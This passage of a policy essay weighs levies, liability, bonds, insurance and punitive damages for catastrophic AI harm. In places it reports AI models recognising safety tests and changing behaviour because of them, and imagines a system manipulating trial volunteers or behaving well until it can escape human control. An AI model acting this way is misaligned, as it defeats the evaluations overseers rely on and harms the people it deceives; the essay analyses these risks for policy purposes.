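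A developer charged according to its test scores also has a reason to improve them without becoming safer. Suppose the developer in the running example can spend money on care or on appearances. Both reduce its measured risk equally well, but only care reduces the real risk. With a 39% rating on top of liability for a quarter of the harm, it spends about $5.4 million on care and $1.5 million on appearances.

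| How the 39% rating is used | Expected harm without gaming | Expected harm with gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Added to liability | $12.5 million | $15.7 million |
| Instead of liability | $16.0 million | $29.5 million |

Gaming weakens the rating in both cases, but it does far more harm when the rating has replaced liability. Expected harm then rises to almost 50% above the original $20 million. Courts base damages on real injuries, so spending on appearances reduces damages less than it improves a score.

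With AI, the model itself may undermine the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes British government tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly recognised evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor had recognised fewer and disclosed more. A later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, seems to act on such suspicions fairly often. According to cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal workings during audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

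cheema's complaint is that Anthropic did not report how this changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. For pricing, that is the most important thing to know. If every model behaved a little better in tests, all the estimates would be too low but safer developers might still get lower bills. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, a more dangerous model could score better than a less dangerous one, and its developer would pay less. A developer with millions of dollars depending on a score would also be tempted to train its models on similar tests, which might teach them to recognise the real ones.

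An assessor could check what models do in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. That may also become harder. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers catch a model's bad behaviour are weakening.

The alternative is to rate the developer's safeguards, as insurers rated the walls of petrol tanks. An assessor can check whether a company releases models in stages, protects them from theft, limits what its agents can access and lets outsiders test a model before launch. A model cannot improve this rating by behaving well only during a test. But nobody yet knows how much each safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so the discounts would be partly guesswork. Developers would also have more reason to adopt the safeguards on the assessor's list than to invent better ones, unless the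 assessor revised the list as quickly as the technology changed.

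## Keeping liability alongside the levy

Courts award damages for harm that has already happened, so liability gives developers a reason to take any precaution that works, including ones no assessor would have listed. This is its main advantage over a rating, which has to estimate risk in advance. The main weakness of liability is that much of the harm never leads to a successful lawsuit. A levy can make up for part of that gap, provided that paying it doesn't reduce the developer's liability.

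### A levy for the harm that courts miss

Shavell works out how to combine the two. Write λ for the fraction of the harm that a firm must pay for when victims sue, and p for the chance that they sue. Each unit of activity then costs the firm

t + λp·y(e) + e,

the levy plus expected damages plus care. As before, the levy has no effect on care. A larger λ brings care closer to the ideal, so the law should set λ at 1 and make firms that lose in court pay for all the harm. The levy's job is to raise the firm's cost per unit to what the unit costs society, y(e) + e. After subtracting what the firm already pays, this leaves

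t = (1 − p)·y(e),

the expected harm that liability misses (Proposition 8).

In the running example, this formula gives a levy of $15 million, three quarters of the $20 million of expected harm. Each release then costs the developer $24 million, the same as it costs society, but the developer still spends $4 million on care instead of the ideal $9 million.

The right levy depends on how much of the harm liability reaches. Amounts are in millions of dollars per release.

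| Share of harm that liability reaches | Care | Expected harm | Best levy | Expected harm plus care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 50 | 48 | 51 |
| 25% | 4 | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| 64% | 7 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| 100% | 9 | 10 | 0 | 19 |

A government that weakened liability and raised the levy to compensate would therefore move up the table, where the developer pays more in total and takes less care. The table also shows that a levy chosen this way may not raise the amount a resilience fund needs. Ten releases a year at $15 million each would raise $150 million, whether the country needed $50 million of respirators or $5 billion.

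The same conclusion holds for firms that differ in how dangerous they are and cannot change that (Proposition 4). In the earlier example, two developers faced a uniform levy of $20 million per release, though one caused $5 million of expected harm per release and the other $35 million. If courts made both pay for a quarter of their harm, the best levy would fall to $15 million, assuming both respond equally to a change in cost. Counting both the levy and expected damages, the safer developer would then pay $16.25 million per release and the more dangerous one $23.75 million. Both totals are closer to the harm each developer causes than $20 million was, though neither matches it.

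### What a payment should count for in court

A legislature that creates a resilience levy could let the payment end a developer's liability, deduct it from any damages, or give it no effect in court. The table compares these rules for a levy of $15 million per release, with figures in millions of dollars. The calculation for the deduction treats the developer's quarter share as a one in four chance of owing the full $1 billion.

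| Effect of the payment in court | Care | Expected harm | Developer's cost per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Reduces damages by $15 million | 3.96 | 20.2 | 23.9 |
| Ends liability | 0 | 100 | 15 |

Immunity from liability produces a licensing effect of $80 million per release. Deducting $15 million from a $1 billion liability has little effect, because a developer that owes $985 million has almost as much reason to prevent a disaster as one that owes the full amount.

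Deductions weaken the incentive to prevent harm more when the harm is small or the payment is large. A $15 million credit would cover a $10 million claim, so the developer would have no financial reason to prevent harm on that scale. Credits that built up from one release to the next would cover increasingly large claims. If courts also deducted voluntary gifts, a pledge as large as the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion would cover the losses from more than two attacks on the scale of NotPetya.

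Anthropic opposes giving developers immunity, a safe harbour (protection from lawsuits for those who meet set conditions) or even a legal presumption in their favour merely for following federal safety rules. If such a presumption halved victims' chances of winning, expected harm in the running example would rise from $20 million to about $28 million. Anthropic is writing about compliance with safety rules, which at least require some precautions. The case against giving developers these protections for paying the levy is stronger, because they can pay it without taking any precautions.

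That difference is also the best argument for some safe harbours. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

Suppose such a certificate removed all liability in the running example, where there is no levy. The developer currently spends $4 million on care and expects to pay $5 million in damages, so it would accept any certificate that required less than $9 million of care. If the certifier required nearly that much, expected harm would fall to about $10 million, half its level under liability. If it required only $2 million, expected harm would rise to about $33 million. The outcome depends on whether certifiers know which precautions matter and insist on them,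 even though developers would prefer a lenient certifier.

*Liability for Misuse of Models*, a LessWrong post on Ball's proposal, describes some safeguards against this. The safe harbour would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, and the government could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations. One variant would limit full protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

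### Making rivals pay the rest

Even under full liability, a developer cannot pay more than it has. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other leading developers should pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty funds, through which American insurers cover the obligations of insolvent insurers.

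Suppose the developer in the running example owes the full $1 billion but has only $250 million, and four equally risky rivals split the other $750 million. The developer still loses everything in a disaster, so it has reason to spend $4 million on care. But its rivals now expect to lose $15 million together on each of its releases. If it spent $9 million on care, they would expect to lose only $7.5 million together, and its own costs would rise by $2.5 million. The rivals could cover that increase and still come out ahead. They would need an agreement to do so, because each would save less than $1.9 million and so wouldn't pay the full amount alone. Friedman expects developers to agree on audits and share safety tools, and suggests an exemption from competition law to make clear that they may.

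The rivals pay only after the developer has run out of money, a condition Friedman calls an exhaustion threshold. Friedman is not sure this is always wise, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough, and a less scrupulous company might acquire its staff and technology. The threshold could instead be, for example, a fixed sum or a percentage of what the developer can pay. But if the rivals started paying once the developer had paid $90 million, the developer would spend only $2 million on care, and expected harm would rise from $20 million to about $33 million. Friedman suggests making the developer repay its rivals over time, which would restore its incentive to take care if it could afford the repayments.

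Friedman replies more broadly that moral hazard already exists. When a developer cannot pay, the victims now bear the loss, whereas under this scheme it would fall on the developer's rivals, who are much better placed to press it to be careful. This is persuasive for losses beyond the developer's means, as long as rivals can find out what precautions it takes. The formula for dividing the loss among rivals is less convincing, because Friedman would estimate riskiness from measures such as computing power, revenue and the number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training), none of which falls when a developer tests more thoroughly. Friedman also acknowledges that rivals will have little to fear if courts rarely hold the developer liable.

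### Insurance and a cap for nuclear power

The American compensation system for nuclear power, which dates from 1957, already combines insurance, shared payments and a limit on liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the system would pay for damage to the public.

| Damage from one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The plant's private insurance |
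| Next $15 billion or so | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor |
| A further $0.8 billion or so | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress decides otherwise |

Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and never more than $24.7 million per reactor a year. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences, which makes it easier for victims to win their claims.

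This system compensates victims well but does little to reward care. In a $10 billion accident, the insurer would pay $500 million and reactor owners would pay the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The charge would be the same for the reactor that failed as for those that had run perfectly. Under Friedman's threshold, rivals would pay only after the responsible firm had paid everything it had.

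Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful. An accident could destroy a very expensive reactor, and a federal regulator licenses every plant. No American accident has reached the second layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers paid about $71 million over the Three Mile Island accident, including cash for evacuated families during the emergency. That record is good evidence that the system compensates people quickly after a modest accident. We can't learn much from it about whether the cap makes operators less careful, because plants have also had to follow strict safety rules.

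The cap could also leave victims without full compensation. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American disaster would be capped at $47.8 billion.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) nevertheless recommends capping AI developers' liability, combined with strict liability, which applies even to a firm that took reasonable care. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a law that set the cap well above a developer's means and required insurance up to the cap would increase the amount at stake. Without a cap, insurance against such uncertain risks might be too expensive to buy. Trout also doubts that raising a cap far beyond $200 billion would make developers more careful, and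 expects it would mainly reduce their activity.

In the running example, suppose the developer has $250 million and the law requires insurance up to a cap of $640 million. If the premium fully reflected the developer's precautions, the developer would spend $7 million on care, and expected harm would fall to $12.5 million. The developer would spend nothing on care if the premium ignored its precautions. Under a cap, a developer can therefore take more care than today, but only if the insurer prices risk well.

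In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil objects that a nuclear-style cap makes sense only to someone who sees liability mainly as a way to compensate victims. Weil wants liability to prevent catastrophes. Limiting reactor operators' liability matters less because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make a powerful AI system safe. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme like the nuclear one, but that the government first build a database of AI incidents, because insurers lack the figures they need to set prices.

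### Oil wells in Texas

A 2001 Texas law tested whether firms behave better when they can no longer escape liability through bankruptcy. Oil producers are supposed to plug their wells after use, but before then a small company could go bankrupt and leave the work to the state. The law required producers to obtain bonds or insurance, so that someone else would pay if they could not. Insurers based their prices on a producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

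Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the bond requirement. Producers had to obtain bonds when they renewed their annual licences between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare the output of firms that already had bonds with that of similar firms that did not yet need them.

According to Boomhower's online appendix, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the business in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17% the year before. The figure for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Small firms that remained cut their output by about 5%, and larger firms with better environmental records took over many of the wells.

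Pollution and accidents also fell. Departing firms left about three unplugged wells a month after the rule, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%. Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas) per active drilling rig fell by 69%, or by 51% after allowing for the trend in neighbouring Louisiana.

The figures for violations and blowouts are less certain than those for output, because they mainly compare Texas before and after the law. But the other rules that Texas changed at the time were largely procedural, and the improvement in violations occurred among small producers, as one would expect if the bonds caused it. The Texas study is better evidence for strengthening liability than the Michigan case, because the Texas law made producers answer for damage they could previously leave to others, whereas Michigan's petrol stations had exchanged a state fund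 for private insurance.

The effect of a bond on the largest AI developers is less clear. Big oil producers could already pay for the damage they were likely to cause, and their conduct did not change. Large developers could similarly pay for a $1 billion disaster, and a bond large enough to affect their conduct might have to cover hundreds of billions of dollars.

Bonds also have to be large enough to cover the harm. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* reports that Texas holds only $565 million in bonds, while plugging and cleaning up its wells could cost $37.9 billion. The state now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 abandoned wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026).

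ProPublica also reports that industry representatives say they have done their part by paying fees on oil production that help states plug wells. Those fees work like a flat levy, and critics of resilience funds fear that AI developers would likewise use their payments to argue that they have already met their obligations. The industry's argument doesn't show that the fees made any producer more careless.

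### Doubts about insurers

Bonds and compulsory insurance help prevent harm only if insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to fail at this for many AI risks, as they did for cyberattacks. Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details. They based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Like a flat levy, such a premium doesn't reward a company for being careful, but the insurer also takes over the company's losses.

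The insurers also failed to anticipate a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums afterwards. AI incidents could be even harder to learn from, because a victim may never find out that an attacker used a model to write the malicious software. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore prefer laws that make developers report incidents and risks, which would at least produce the missing data.

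Their criticism is strongest where insurance covers most of a developer's losses. A developer that cannot buy enough insurance bears the rest itself, so liability can influence it directly even if insurers measure risk badly. Even then, a victim who cannot tell that a model was involved will not sue the developer, so liability and reporting rules help each other.

Strict liability could also make insurance more expensive for everyone. According to an abstract on LexBlog, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld objects that people would pay twice for the same protection, through their own health insurance and through higher prices that cover the company's liability insurance. This objection is stronger for ordinary injuries than for catastrophes, which are rarer and could cause losses beyond what people's own policies pay.

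Replacing liability with insurance would not solve these problems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, points out that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause unless liability makes them responsible for those costs.

### What the lawsuits of 2026 leave unsettled

In the running example, the developer knows it will pay for a quarter of the harm. Real developers can only guess their share, because American law on harm from AI is still unsettled.

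On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The suits rely on consumer protection laws (Phillips, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Meta had already agreed to an $18 billion settlement of similar claims about social media and children's safety (Marc Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

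California's suit, filed on 16 November, is closer to the dangers that resilience funds address. It concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and accuses OpenAI of developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

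The state is suing under a law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct, take any profits from the alleged violations and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it found one for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it found that they had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, they would owe $5 billion.

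OpenAI's promise of $1 billion for cyber defence in September did not stop California from suing two months later. One of the defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, which makes the resilience grants. The promise may still have influenced other officials.

This uncertainty makes it hard to set a levy by Shavell's formula, because the right amount depends heavily on the share of the harm that liability covers. A legislature could start with a provisional levy and revise it as courts decide cases, or it could clarify the law.

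The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has drafted a bill for states that want to clarify liability. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), published in July, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines this as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. Victims would not have to prove negligence, and developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

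If several developers had contributed to the model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them, and the developer that paid could recover shares from the others. A developer that let people download a model would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would preserve all existing claims and override contracts that limit victims' remedies. It contains no provision allowing a developer to deduct a payment into a resilience fund.

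In Shavell's terms, the bill would increase p, because more victims would win. But it would not require insurance, so a developer could still owe more than it had. Ordinary law would still govern a disaster just below the bill's thresholds. A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), addresses a basic open question, whether an AI model counts as a product. It would declare the most capable models to be products, so that the law on defective goods applied to them. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

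### Damages for near misses

Weil thinks courts could apply strict liability to AI without a new law, as they do when someone's dynamite or pet tiger injures a neighbour. Under ordinary negligence law, victims must show that the developer neglected an established precaution that would have prevented the harm. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, and seldom whether the trip was worth the danger. If a developer ran all the usual tests and released a dangerous model anyway, a court would probably focus on the tests rather than on whether the release was worth the danger.

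Strict liability alone cannot deal with disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Weil therefore proposes that courts impose punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In Weil's example, a system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers and manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate them and also pay for the risk that a system this deceptive could have done something far worse.

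Suppose that in the running example, ten near misses happen for every $1 billion disaster, and care prevents both equally well. The developer expects to avoid paying $750 million of the cost of each disaster. If courts charged it an extra $75 million for each near miss, it would face the full cost of its risk and spend $9 million on care. It could also afford each of these payments, whereas a single $1 billion bill might bankrupt it.

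The method depends on near misses being common. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion at a time. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge for a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion, but with only ten near misses the limit would be $100 billion. Weil gives the same ratios and recognises that a system capable of planning might give no warning, because it might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control.

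Courts would also have to estimate how large a catastrophe each near miss could have become, which brings back the problem of measuring risk. The intruders at Hugging Face reached five customer datasets, and experts could disagree by a factor of a thousand about what might have happened instead. A developer that expected to pay for every near miss would also have more reason to hide them. If California's allegation about undisclosed incidents is correct, that temptation already exists. Punitive damages would therefore need to come with strict reporting duties and whistleblower protection.

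### Disasters that leave nobody to sue

Suppose the disaster in the running example would cost $1 trillion instead of $1 billion, while the developer still has only $250 million to lose. The developer would spend $4 million on care, as before, leaving a 2% chance of disaster and expected harm of $20 billion. The best level of care would be about $315 million, which would cut the chance to about 0.03%. Shavell's formula would set the levy at almost $20 billion per release. A levy that large would probably stop the release, but if the developer went ahead, the chance of disaster would still be 2%.

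Friedman's scheme would also put the rivals' money at stake, but only until that ran out too. In the most extreme cases, liability would fail even if there were enough money to pay damages. Weil points out that nobody can sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe could still leave the courts unable to function.

For these dangers, a government has to require precautions or block a release before any harm occurs. Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency could review the results of outside evaluations and forbid a developer to release further models until it had corrected a violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, the law could make the agency go to court first, with a faster procedure for urgent dangers. These powers can protect people from a developer with nothing left to lose, but they depend on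 evaluations that models may recognise as tests, and on officials being willing to act on the results.

The American government already uses direct rules where it has removed the financial risk of liability. It promises to pay any damages that contractors at its own nuclear sites owe the public after an accident, so those damages give the contractors no reason to take care. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Energy can penalise contractors for safety violations even if nobody has been hurt, and their directors and employees can face criminal charges for knowingly breaking the rules. A developer that had paid its resilience levy would still need to face penalties of this kind.
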